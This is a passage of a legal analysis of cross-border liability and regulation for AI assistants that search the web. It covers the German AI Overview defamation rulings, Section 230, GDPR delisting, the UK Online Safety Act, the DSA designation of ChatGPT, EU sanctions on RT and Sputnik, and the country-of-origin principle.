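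These rulings decide which court can hear a case. The Rome II Regulation determines which law governs copyright claims, but Article 1(2)(g) excludes violations of privacy and personality rights, including defamation. The European Commission had proposed applying the law of the place of harm. Media companies feared defending themselves under foreign libel laws, and the European Parliament wanted a rule that favored publishers more. The legislators could not agree, so they left the subject out of the regulation in 2007.

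Each member state therefore applies its own rule. In Germany, the injured person can insist on the law of the place where the harm occurred. Dutch courts apply Rome II by analogy, which usually gives the same result. In Belgium, the claimant can choose the law of the place where the defendant acted or the law of the place of harm, unless the defendant could not have foreseen harm there. A provider that had estimated the reader's location would struggle to show that the harm was unforeseeable.

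A provider with an Irish subsidiary could also invoke the EU's country-of-origin principle, under which an online service is regulated mainly by the member state where it is established. The CJEU held in *eDate* that, under this principle, other member states should generally not impose stricter requirements on a service than its home state does. A court in Munich might therefore have to compare German and Irish law before ruling against the provider, and apply the more lenient of the two.

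### Why a Munich court treated the answer as Google's own

In January 2026, when people typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop into Google, it suggested adding the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam). If they accepted, Google displayed an AI Overview, an AI-written summary above the ordinary results. The summary began with "yes", described the business as known for dubious practices, and advised customers on what to do about subscription traps.

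According to LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, the AI had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. It cited a law firm's warning that discussed those companies but did not mention the publisher. The publisher and a subsidiary complained on February 2. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to the address they had used, so they used its online form. Three weeks later, Google asked for more information.

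On May 28, the court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed statements. Google had argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information. German courts hold search engines responsible for ordinary results only after someone has notified them of an obvious violation. The judges held that this rule did not apply to the AI Overview, because it was Google's own statement. The overview organized the material in its own way, with a "yes" in answer to the question and advice. Most importantly, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The judges held Google responsible for the output because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms.

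Google's lawyers also argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, where a publisher is liable for a false statement that makes sense by itself, even if readers could find the truth inside the paper. They added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

Two of the court's other reasons apply to AI assistants generally. A search engine cannot easily verify what strangers have written, but an AI provider can compare its own summary with the pages it used. And if the provider were not responsible for an invented connection, the victim might have nobody to sue, since the claim appears on none of the linked pages. The court was less convincing when it gave Google's freedom of expression little weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion. Readers may benefit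 from justified criticism of a business whether a person or an algorithm wrote it.

The judges dealt with the international questions quickly. They had jurisdiction because the publisher's centre of interests was in Munich. Rome II did not apply, so they used the German choice-of-law rule and applied German law, as the claimants had requested. The text was mainly addressed to German speakers, and the judges did not consider where Google's servers were. They also refused to limit the order to Germany.

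Vetrugno (2026) points out in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the ruling applied an unusual theory of liability to an ordinary falsehood. The theory may not survive: Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on June 12 that Google would appeal. The newsletter contentaware, in *Does Google own its AI Overviews answers?*, quotes the company as saying that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors". It also accuses Google of inconsistency, because the company defends AI output as something new in copyright cases. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since new wording can report old facts, but they are hard to reconcile when the AI has invented the facts.

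### Mistaken identity, perfume and surgery

A court in Aachen soon followed the Munich ruling in a case about a person. Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that a former chief physician learned on August 28, 2026 that Google's AI Mode, which answers searches with longer generated texts, attributed another professor's criminal conviction to him. He wrote to Google about the mistake that day, but Google declined to act, even after a lawyer's letter.

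On September 24, the court prohibited three versions of the text. It said that if Google had put the doctor's objections to its own AI, the AI would have identified the statements as false. According to Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?*, the court issued the order without first hearing Google's defense.

Other German courts have rejected claims over AI answers that stayed closer to the truth or to their sources. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court dismissed a competition claim by plastic surgeons because the disputed medical summary was "ultimately not false" in context, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*. In June 2026, a perfume company lost a trademark case in Berlin over AI texts that directed shoppers to cheaper imitations. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the texts largely reflected the ordinary search results and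 linked to a source for each statement, so the judges did not treat them as Google's own commercial communication.

These cases don't settle what happens when an assistant accurately summarizes a defamatory page. A provider could rely on the Berlin decision, but that decision applied trademark law, where the question is whether a company is promoting goods or services, not whether it has damaged somebody's reputation. SKW Schwarz warns that independently processing search results may be enough to make the answer the provider's own, even if nothing in it is invented. That seems the safer assumption for a provider whose model rewrites everything it retrieves.

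LG Berlin II (2026) noted that Google's AI generates a new text for each search, so nobody can be sure of getting the same answer twice. A claimant who does not save a screenshot may therefore be unable to prove what the assistant wrote. But a provider can still face an order after the disputed text has disappeared. The Munich court granted one in that situation, reasoning that the AI might produce the text again.

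### The American position

American law gives defendants more protection. Under the First Amendment, public figures must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the risk that it was. Private individuals generally have to prove at least negligence. Under Australian law, as the High Court described it, a publisher can be liable even if it took reasonable care and meant no harm. The Munich court did not require fault before ordering Google to stop.

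In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a journalist gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first responded that it could not open the link, then invented a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, holding that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the text as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors and the journalist's own doubts. She also found that Walters had not proved fault or any loss. The Munich court rejected a similar argument about warnings, but the users there had less reason to be suspicious.

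The judge did not have to consider Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 statute that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider." If an assistant's answer counts as somebody else's information, the assistant's provider cannot be liable for defamation, even if the victim has complained. But anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information is also a content provider and has no immunity for it.

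Courts have applied the immunity to automated extracts. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result ran together two unrelated entries in a list of Texas court cases, so that Colin O'Kroley's name appeared beside the words "indecency with a child". Much as in the Munich case, the extract merged two strangers' stories into one accusation. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee and three other states, held that Google was immune because it had only shortened and displayed text from another source.

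A generated summary is harder to classify, because the model writes new sentences. Courts often use a test from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), under which a service loses immunity if it contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. An assistant that accurately summarizes a libelous article has a reasonable case for immunity, since the accusation came from the newspaper. That argument is not available if the assistant connects a publisher to a scam that no source mentions, because no one else provided that information. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI output loses protection when it goes beyond selecting or digesting existing content. His remark has no legal force and doesn't settle when a digest becomes something new.

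In the United States, a provider has its strongest case when its AI system accurately summarizes what it retrieves. An accurate summary is riskier in common-law countries without a rule like Section 230, because a person who repeats a libel can be as liable as the person who first published it.

### Personal data and Article 3

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable living person, whether true or false. A person can complain under it without showing damage to their reputation. The company that decides why and how to process the data, called the controller, needs a legal basis for doing so and must keep the data accurate.

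Under Article 3(1), the GDPR applies when a company processes personal data in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, wherever the processing takes place. An Irish subsidiary that provides an assistant to Europeans could therefore not avoid the GDPR by using servers in Virginia to fetch pages. The regulation applies even if the person named in the assistant's answer lives outside the EU.

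Article 3(2) of the GDPR covers companies without an EU establishment if they process data about people in the EU while offering them goods or services or monitoring their behavior there. These conditions fit an assistant's user better than the person the user asks about. If the question is about a surgeon in Munich who has never used the service, the provider could argue that it offered her nothing, and a single question about her may not count as monitoring. This gap matters mainly for smaller foreign providers, since the largest ones have European offices.

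Not every country has a separate territorial rule for data protection. Jeon explains in *A Study on International Jurisdiction and Governing Law Regarding Generative AI Models* that Korean lawyers generally apply the ordinary jurisdiction rule for torts to data-protection claims, even to a request for access to one's own data.

The recent German cases provide little guidance on the GDPR. The Munich claimants were companies, which the regulation does not protect. The Aachen doctor could have invoked it, but Löffel Abrar reports that the court based its order on the German Civil Code and his general right of personality.

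### Is an assistant bound to leave out a delisted page?

In 1998, the Barcelona newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices about the auction of Mario Costeja González's property, because he owed social security contributions. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them. Spain's data protection authority let the newspaper keep the notices, which it had been legally required to print, but told Google to stop showing them in searches for his name.

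In *Google Spain* (2014), Google argued that EU law did not apply because its American parent ran the search engine and its Spanish subsidiary only sold advertising. The CJEU held that the two activities were inseparable, so EU law applied. It also held that Google was a controller of the personal data in its results. A person can therefore ask a search engine to remove a page from the results for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, for example because it is out of date. The search engine can refuse if the public's interest in finding the page is stronger, particularly when the person has a role in public life.

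A delisted page stays online, and people can still find it with other search terms. Delisting works when a person types a query and receives a list of links, but an AI assistant complicates it.

Suppose somebody asks an assistant whether Costeja González ever had money trouble. If the model searches for his name through a search company that has delisted the page, and that company applies the same filter to the results it supplies, the page will not appear. But the model might instead search for social security auctions in Barcelona in 1998. That query doesn't contain his name, so the search company could lawfully return the notice, and the model would find his name there and include it in the answer. The user, having asked about him by name, would receive the information that the delisting was meant to keep out of searches for his name.

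The provider may also have its own index. Google's decision to delist a page does not automatically bind another company, which may not even know about the request. A person who wants the page left out of an assistant's answers would ordinarily have to ask the assistant's provider too, and that provider would have to weigh the person's privacy against the public interest itself.

The CJEU has not yet applied *Google Spain* to an AI assistant, but the judgment's reasoning fits one well. The Court was worried that searching for a name gives anyone a structured overview of a person's life, assembled from pages that would otherwise have been hard to connect. An assistant goes further by reading the pages and writing the overview. In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court also limited a search engine's duties over sensitive data, such as criminal convictions, because it is responsible for linking to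 a page rather than for the data on it. That distinction is harder to apply to an assistant that states the conviction in its own answer.

A provider could object that the user performed the retrieval. This is a fair argument if the user pastes in the article's web address, because delisting was never meant to stop people from opening a page they already knew about. The argument is much weaker if the user asks an open question about a named person. The provider should probably then have the same duty as a search engine once that person has made a justified delisting request. To comply, it would need to check both the user's question and the draft answer for the name, since a filter on search queries would miss those rephrased without it.

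The best-known GDPR complaint about a chatbot's answers concerned made-up rather than retrieved information. In March 2025, the Austrian privacy organization noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his sons, alongside correct details about his family and home town. noyb relied on the duty to keep personal data accurate. It also noted that ChatGPT had since begun searching the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story. Web search can correct false answers like this one, but it can also retrieve true information, such as a past debt, that a person has a legal right to have delisted.

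### A blocked article about an accountant

Suppose a newspaper in Antwerp reports that an accountant in Utrecht took bribes. She sues in the Netherlands, where a court finds the accusation false and orders the newspaper to keep the article from Dutch readers. The newspaper geoblocks it in the Netherlands but leaves it online in Belgium. Later, a man in Utrecht who is thinking of hiring her asks an AI assistant about her. The provider's Belgian server opens the article, and the assistant tells him that she took bribes.

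The newspaper published its article in Belgium, but after the block it did not publish it to this reader in the Netherlands, because he never saw its page. The accountant could argue that the newspaper should have expected others to repeat the story. English courts have accepted that a publisher may have to pay for the foreseeable repetition of a libel, but a newspaper that has blocked the country as ordered has a good answer to that argument.

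The provider has published the accusation in the Netherlands, in its own words and to one reader. If the accountant sued the provider's Irish subsidiary, a Dutch court would have jurisdiction because her centre of interests is in Utrecht. The court would probably apply Dutch law because her reputation suffered in the Netherlands. The server's location in Belgium would not help the provider. The small audience might reduce any damages, although other potential clients may have asked the same question.

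The provider's best defense is that it didn't know about the judgment. Websites can send error code 451 to show that they have blocked a page for legal reasons, but this newspaper would send it only to Dutch visitors, so the Belgian server would receive an ordinary page, perhaps with no mention of the court case. The provider would lose this defense once the accountant sent it the judgment. If the assistant repeated the accusation after that, the provider would be in much the same position as Google in Aachen. The accountant could also use the GDPR to demand that the provider stop processing inaccurate data about her.

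The man who asked has published nothing by reading the answer. If he forwards it to his business partner, he publishes the accusation himself.

The assistant need not refuse to discuss the accountant. It could say that a Belgian newspaper accused her of taking bribes and that a Dutch court found the accusation false. In most countries that would be a lawful report of a court case, and it would help the man in Utrecht more than repeating only the accusation or saying nothing.

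If the man had asked from Brussels, the provider would have published the same sentence in Belgium, where the newspaper's article is still online. Unlike the Anne Frank Fonds, whose rights do not extend to Belgium, the accountant has a reputation to protect there too. She could also ask the Dutch court to compensate her for the harm in Belgium, though the court might have to apply Belgian law to that part of her claim.

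## Sanctions, blocking orders and online safety rules

A Dutch judge might apply Belgian law to part of the accountant's claim, but regulators and prosecutors enforce only their own state's rules. Authorities in several countries can therefore act against the same answer without having to decide which country's law should govern it.

### Users, target markets and output

Legislatures usually define a statute's reach by naming a link between the service and the country. Under section 4 of Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023*, any of three links is enough for a search service:

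- It has a significant number of users in the United Kingdom.
- The United Kingdom is one of its target markets.
- People there can use it, and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its search content presents a material risk of significant harm to them.

The second link is a form of the targeting test, and the third is an accessibility test with an added condition. *Protecting people in the UK from illegal online content* (2025), a notice from the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, confirms that the duties apply wherever a service is based.

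The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies when a company offers an intermediary service to people or businesses in the Union, even if the company is established elsewhere. The company must have a substantial connection with the EU, such as a large number of users there or activities aimed at a member state, so the DSA does not cover a service merely because Europeans can open it.

The EU's AI Act covers a foreign provider if people use its AI system's output in the EU, so it can apply to a summary written in Virginia and read in Amsterdam. But the Act does little to regulate which web pages an assistant may read. For general-purpose assistants, its rules mostly concern transparency and the documentation and safety of the underlying models.

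None of these links depends on where the provider keeps its servers, so a regulator can ignore the Belgian server, even though it is central to a claim about copying.

National differences still matter under the DSA because it leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU laws and member state law. An answer that infringes Dutch copyright could count as illegal content even if it is lawful in Belgium.

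### When an assistant is a search engine

Lawmakers drafted the DSA and the Online Safety Act mainly with social networks and search engines in mind. Regulators have had to fit AI assistants into those categories, and web search has been the most important feature in deciding where they fit.

#### Britain

The British Act's *Interpretation and final provisions* (2024) defines a search engine as including any service or functionality that lets a person search some websites or databases, but not one that searches only a single site. Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, explained in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) how the rules apply to AI. Nation.Cymru, a Welsh news site, reported that tools that let users search more than one website or database are search services.

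According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Turning on web search can therefore bring a previously unregulated chatbot under the Act.

Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, questions whether web search is enough to bring an AI system's output under the Act's duties for search services. Those duties cover only what users may encounter in search results, which the Act defines as content presented "in response to a search request made by the user". If the model starts the search and writes its own query, the user may not have made a search request. Even if the user did make one, text that the model generates rather than finds would fall outside the duties.

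The first part of this objection contradicts the providers' usual position. When a publisher complains about a fetch, providers say the user did it, but a provider resisting Ofcom would say its model did the searching. The first part also relies on a rather narrow reading of "request", since somebody who asks an assistant about today's train strikes plainly wants it to look them up. The second part is harder to answer because a summary of a web page is partly found and partly generated, and the Act gives no method for separating the two.

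The definition has another gap. A search engine counts as included in a service only if its controller also controls the rest of the service. A provider that sends its queries to Microsoft's Bing might therefore argue that the search engine is Microsoft's and not part of the assistant. Ofcom could reply that the assistant itself enables people to search, whoever maintains the index. That seems the better reading, because the definition covers any "functionality" with that effect.

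Politicians have also had trouble with the boundary. Westminster Brief's *Online Safety* records a minister telling the House of Commons in November 2025 that the Act covered some chatbots with live search. The chair of the science and technology committee replied that ministers and Ofcom had given her committee conflicting evidence about generative AI. In March 2026, two other ministers acknowledged in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) that the Act had an "uneven application" to AI services, and proposed a power to extend it.

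Parliament granted that power in April, in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Ministers can now extend the rules to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, to reduce harm from illegal AI content or from the use of AI to commit certain serious offences (Stephenson Harwood, *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, 2026). They have not yet used the power. The government opened a consultation on December 8, 2026 that runs until January 26, 2027, with regulations to follow later in 2027 (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). The proposals extend to tools that act on a user's behalf, which could include browser agents.

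Until those regulations arrive, an assistant that searches the web has duties that a chatbot without search may not have. Ofcom can fine a company that breaches these duties up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The government is also seeking powers outside the Online Safety Act. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Elle Smith, 2026) describes an October proposal to let the government inspect AI companies, wherever they are located, and test their products.

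#### The European Union

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function has about 159 million. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can answer questions by searching the web (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026).

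Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the DSA's definition of a search engine as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format" in which they can find related information. The words "in any format" make it easier to include an AI assistant in the definition, because a written answer is a format.

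The Commission and OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT as an ordinary search engine under the DSA since 2024, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). The designation adds heavier duties, which begin to apply around the turn of the year. OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content, pay for independent audits, and give researchers access to data. The Commission supervises ChatGPT together with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because ChatGPT's main establishment in the EU is OpenAI Ireland, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

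Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) says the rules should cover a request for the names of candidates in a local election, but perhaps not a conversation about whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine reply that the decision does not appear to separate the two functions, and that OpenAI must in any case assess "related systems", which might include the chat.

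The disagreement hardly matters when a page has just been retrieved, since both sides accept that the rules cover retrieval. The case is harder when the user asks about the same page ten minutes later, because the model can answer from text already in its input without searching again. It would be strange if the duties that applied to the first answer did not apply to the second.

Stan also argues that the alternative label, "very large online platform", would have helped OpenAI. Platforms carry what their users upload, and the law generally shields them from liability for it, so calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers are other people's content. The search-engine label avoids that implication but doesn't settle who is liable for an answer. A search engine is an "intermediary service", and the DSA's fifth recital (Council of the EU, 2022) describes such services chiefly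 as transmitting, caching or hosting information. An assistant that writes its own sentences fits none of these descriptions well, as the Munich court's treatment of Google's AI Overview suggests.

Providers may have a commercial reason to accept being classed as search engines. Search Engine Journal reports that a July 2026 decision under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act, lets assistants that count as search engines under that law obtain Google's search data. A company that applied for the data as a search engine would find it awkward to tell another regulator that it is not one.

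#### Australia

In Australia, industry bodies draft online safety codes and the eSafety Commissioner registers them, which makes them enforceable. In 2023 the commissioner held back the first code for search engines because Microsoft and Google had begun adding generative AI to their search products and the draft did not cover it. The revised code, which took effect in March 2024, requires search engines to take steps against child abuse material in their results, including AI-generated material.

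A second search code, on content unsuitable for children, took effect on December 27, 2025. It gave search engines six months to introduce age checks for signed-in users. Both codes apply to the service that people in Australia receive.

A service that could fall under several Australian codes follows the one that best fits its predominant purpose. Google's AI answers therefore belong under the search code, but an assistant that people use mostly for writing and conversation may belong under the rules for other internet services, which also impose duties on AI chatbots. A web-search feature could therefore make an assistant a search service in the UK but not in Australia.

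### RT and Sputnik in an assistant's answer

Since March 2022, Article 2f of EU Regulation 833/2014 has banned the broadcasting of certain Russian state media, beginning with RT and Sputnik. As quoted in the CJEU's *Traugott Ickeroth* (2026), it forbids operators to broadcast "any content by" the listed outlets, or to "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to" such a broadcast, for example through cable, satellite, internet service providers, video-sharing platforms or applications. The EU added eight more outlets to the list in 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *EU restrictive measures in response to situation in Ukraine*.

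Suppose a user in Germany asks an assistant about the war in Ukraine, and a server in Virginia opens an article on RT's website. Under Article 13, the regulation applies within the EU, to companies incorporated in a member state wherever they act, and to any company for business done at least partly in the EU. A provider that serves Germans through an Irish subsidiary could not avoid it by fetching the article in the United States. It is harder to determine whether the assistant's answer falls within the ban.

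#### What chatbots cited

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, tested how often this happens. The researchers put questions about the war to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. On each of five topics, such as peace talks and Ukrainian refugees, they asked one neutral question, one that assumed a pro-Russian view, and one that demanded material to support such a view. They asked all fifteen questions in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, which gave 300 responses. They used new accounts and VPNs in Spain, France, Germany and Italy.

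About 18% of the responses cited sources that the study attributed to the Russian state. The proportion was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for the demands, which the study calls malicious. ChatGPT cited the most such sources and Gemini the fewest. The language of the question made little difference.

The 18% figure does not measure sanctions violations, because the study counted every source it linked to the Russian state, including covert websites and official bodies such as the foreign ministry, and only some of these are on the EU's list. The study also counted citations without measuring how much of a source's content each answer passed on. Each chatbot answered only fifteen questions on each topic, so differences between chatbots on a single topic may be due to chance.

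Still, the study is good evidence that the providers had no reliable filter. DeepSeek's sources included RT and Sputnik themselves. The VPNs gave the providers an IP address in an EU country, so the providers could not easily claim that the users appeared to be elsewhere.

A list of banned websites would not be enough, because a filter that looked only for RT's own address would miss RT articles reposted elsewhere. In response to demands for a list of Ukrainian war crimes in three languages, ChatGPT cited an English-language RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted.

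#### Does a summary contribute to a broadcast?

The European Commission told Google in 2022 that the ban covers search engines. It relied on the point in *Google Spain* that a search engine makes a page accessible to people who would not otherwise have found it. The Commission reasoned that Google would facilitate or contribute to the public's access to RT and Sputnik content if it did not remove the two outlets from its results. An assistant that picks an RT article for somebody who asked about the war also facilitates access to that content, and it delivers some of the content itself.

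But the letter is weak authority, because in a disclaimer the European Commission described its position as informal and left the interpretation of the law to the courts. ISD's *Banning RT and Sputnik across Europe* describes a narrower reading, under which the ban covers only linear services, such as television and radio channels, and not on-demand video or posts by individual users. On that reading, an assistant that answers in text would not contribute to anything the ban covers. The article also notes that the Commission's broad reading conflicts with an EU rule against making online services monitor everything they carry.

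In *Traugott Ickeroth*, which arose from criminal proceedings against three individuals, the Court of Justice has since clarified who counts as an operator. In guidance first issued in 2022, the European Commission (2023) had limited the term to people and companies engaged in a commercial or professional activity. In its updated guidance, the European Commission (2026) reports that, according to the Court, the activity need not be economic. Someone who runs a website on voluntary donations can be an operator, and neither the extent nor the duration of the broadcasting matters. AI companies were already commercial operators, so the change matters more to a volunteer who runs a free assistant on an open model and can no longer rely on being an amateur.

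That leaves the meaning of "broadcast" and of "content by" a listed outlet. The assistant might give the German user at least three kinds of answer:

- It reproduces most of an RT article, with a link.
- It says that RT made an accusation, attributes it and reports what other sources found.
- It repeats a claim from the article as fact, without mentioning RT.

On the Commission's reading, the first answer is probably unlawful because it delivers the banned content to a member of the public in the EU. The provider could plausibly object that a reply to one person is not a broadcast in the ordinary sense of the word, but the regulation also covers transmission through applications, and anyone who asks can get the same answer.

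The second answer is much easier to defend. Under the Commission's guidance, other news outlets may refer to RT's reports to inform their audiences, unless this is a pretext for passing on the content or their conduct has that effect. An assistant that explains what RT alleged and why others dispute it is doing something similar. The EU's General Court upheld the ban in *RT France* (2022) partly because it was temporary and left RT free to carry on activities other than broadcasting. A reading of the ban that prevented Europeans from learning what Russian state media say would be harder to justify as a proportionate limit on free expression.

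The third answer may do the most to spread propaganda, because the reader cannot tell where the claim came from. The ban is also hardest to apply to this answer, because a paraphrased claim may no longer be RT's content and may also appear on many lawful websites. Copyright law distinguishes an author's expression from the facts, but that distinction is of limited use here because the ban is meant to stop the message from spreading. A close paraphrase of a whole RT article might therefore still count as RT's content.

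Under Article 10 of the regulation, people are not liable if they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that their actions would breach it. A provider could use this defense for the article on the Azerbaijani site, at least until someone reported it. The defense would be much weaker for a page fetched from RT's own domain, which has been on public lists of blocked sites for years. The regulation also prohibits knowingly and intentionally participating in circumvention, which could cover a company that promoted its assistant as a way to read banned media.

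A court would have to settle most of these questions. Maristany de las Casas asked the Commission to explain how the sanctions apply when a chatbot cites a banned outlet. Guidance on attribution and quotation would help providers more than a reminder that the ban is broad.

### Blocking a website and regulating an assistant

Many governments block websites by ordering internet access providers, the companies that connect homes and phones to the internet, to cut off access. A provider can stop its customers from reaching RT's website directly. But when a customer uses an AI assistant, the provider carries only an encrypted connection to the assistant. The assistant requests the RT page from a data center abroad, over a network whose operator never received the order. The user can therefore read about the blocked page without anyone disobeying the order.

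Whether a server abroad helps the assistant's provider therefore depends on whom a law addresses.

| Who has the duty | Example | Effect of fetching from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access provider | An order to block a website | The request never meets the block |
| Source site | A law requiring age checks for local visitors | The site sees a foreign visitor and may not run the check |
| Assistant's provider | China's rules on generative AI | None, if the service is offered to people in the country |
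| User | Russia's fine for seeking out extremist material | Little, since the user is still in the country |

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that provide generated content to the public in mainland China. They make the provider responsible as the producer of that content, so a Chinese regulator need not determine whether the user or the provider performed the retrieval. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies take technical measures against it, which can include ordering networks to block the assistant itself.

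In July 2025 a court in Ankara ordered a block on about fifty of Grok's posts after it insulted President Erdoğan and Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. The authorities could single out these posts because Grok had replied publicly on X, where each post has its own web address. A private answer from an assistant has no address that an internet access provider could block. A government that objected to one would have to persuade the company running the assistant to change its system, or block the whole service.

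In March 2024, India's government told platforms to get permission before offering insufficiently tested AI models to Indian users. Shortly before, a minister had complained about an answer Google's Gemini had given about Prime Minister Modi. The government dropped the requirement two weeks later, after technology companies objected, but still insisted that AI output comply with Indian law.

Since September 2025, Russian law has made users liable to a fine of 3,000 to 5,000 rubles for deliberately searching for and gaining access to material on the official list of extremist works, including through a VPN. A user in Moscow who asks a foreign assistant to find a listed book has arguably done the searching, even though the server that opened the page is in another country. It is less clear whether reading a summary counts as gaining access to the book. The user would bear the risk without being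 able to control which pages the model opens.

### Sites that leave instead of checking ages

Laws that require websites to check visitors' ages have led to a different kind of geoblock. Some operators close their sites to the whole territory because they think the checks cost too much or threaten visitors' privacy, as Bluesky did in Mississippi. Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, blocked visitors from Texas in March 2024 and from France in June 2025. The US Supreme Court upheld the Texas law the same month. The image-sharing site Imgur blocked British users in September 2025, while the data protection regulator was investigating how its owner handled children's information and checked their ages.

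In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because ChatGPT had no age checks. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to visitors from Italy for about four weeks while it made changes.

Blocking British visitors can be a practical way for a small site to avoid British regulation. Ofcom has taken no further action against several file-sharing sites that did so. A hobby forum run by American volunteers might do the same to avoid the risk assessments that the Online Safety Act requires.

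Suppose a British adult asks an assistant how to repair an old synthesizer, and the provider's server in Virginia finds the answer on such a forum. The post is legal in Britain. The volunteers blocked the country to avoid paperwork, and the block doesn't protect the rights of any British author or claimant. The manuscripts site, by contrast, uses a geoblock because the Fonds still holds a Dutch copyright. If a page opens normally, a fetcher cannot tell which kind of block it has, and even a site that refuses access may not give the reason. Requiring assistants to observe every geoblock would therefore keep people from a great deal of lawful material.

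The position changes if the user is a child and the source is a pornographic site. The site has avoided its duty to check ages by leaving the country, and the assistant's server can retrieve its content without an age check. But the assistant's provider may have its own duty, as a search service, to protect children from harmful results. It could not rely on the site to have checked the user's age, because the site dealt only with the assistant's server.

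### Can France regulate an assistant from Ireland?

A provider with an Irish subsidiary could also invoke the country-of-origin principle against regulators in other member states. Under Article 3 of the 2000 e-commerce directive, those states may not restrict an online service established elsewhere in the EU for reasons within the field the directive covers. They can make exceptions to protect, for example, minors, public health or consumers, but only through a measure against a specific service. Before acting, they must ordinarily ask the home state to act and notify the Commission.

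*Google Ireland v KommAustria* (2023) tested whether a state could use that exception for a whole industry. A 2020 Austrian law required large communication platforms, wherever they were established, to set up systems for handling complaints about illegal content and publish regular reports. Google, Meta and TikTok, all based in Ireland for this purpose, challenged the Austrian regulator's decision that the law applied to them. SCL's *Platforms may not have additional obligations imposed on them* (2023) summarizes Advocate General Szpunar's opinion that general rules for a category of services would split the EU's internal market into national regimes.

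The CJEU agreed in November 2023 that a general and abstract law applying to every provider in a category is not a measure against a given service, so Austria could not rely on the exception.

Two companies established in the Czech Republic raised the same problem when they challenged France's age-check rules for pornographic sites. SCL's *Advocate General issues opinion on country of origin principle* (2025) reports that Szpunar again advised that a state must use the directive's exception and cannot get round it by imposing general obligations on foreign providers. He did not think the French rules' connection with criminal law mattered.

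The same reasoning would restrict a French law requiring every assistant with web search to leave out pages that French courts had found unlawful. France could apply the law to assistants whose providers are established in France. For ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers from Ireland, France would first have to ask the Irish authorities to act and then take a measure against that particular service. An American provider with no establishment in the EU would not have this protection, which gives large companies another reason to keep an Irish subsidiary.

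The principle would not help a provider against the Anne Frank Fonds, because the directive excludes copyright. It also does not weaken the EU's own rules, including the DSA and the ban on RT.

Szpunar's 2025 opinion also dealt with Coyote, a driving-assistance service that processes drivers' alerts about the road. France had forbidden such services to pass on alerts that could help drivers evade certain roadside checks. The company hoped to rely on the EU rule against general monitoring, which ISD's article invoked against the Commission's reading of the RT ban. Szpunar thought the rule did not protect Coyote as a host, because Coyote transformed its users' reports into a new layer of information instead of just storing and sharing them. An AI assistant transforms what it retrieves far more. If courts follow his reasoning, a provider that defends its summaries as new text may find it harder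 to object to an authority's order to check them all.

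## Conflicting national orders and their enforcement

Inside the EU, France must ordinarily let Ireland act first against a service established in Ireland. No such rule exists between Britain and the United States, or between Canada and Australia. If two of these countries have a claim over an assistant's answer, each applies its own law, and the provider has to work out whether it can obey both.

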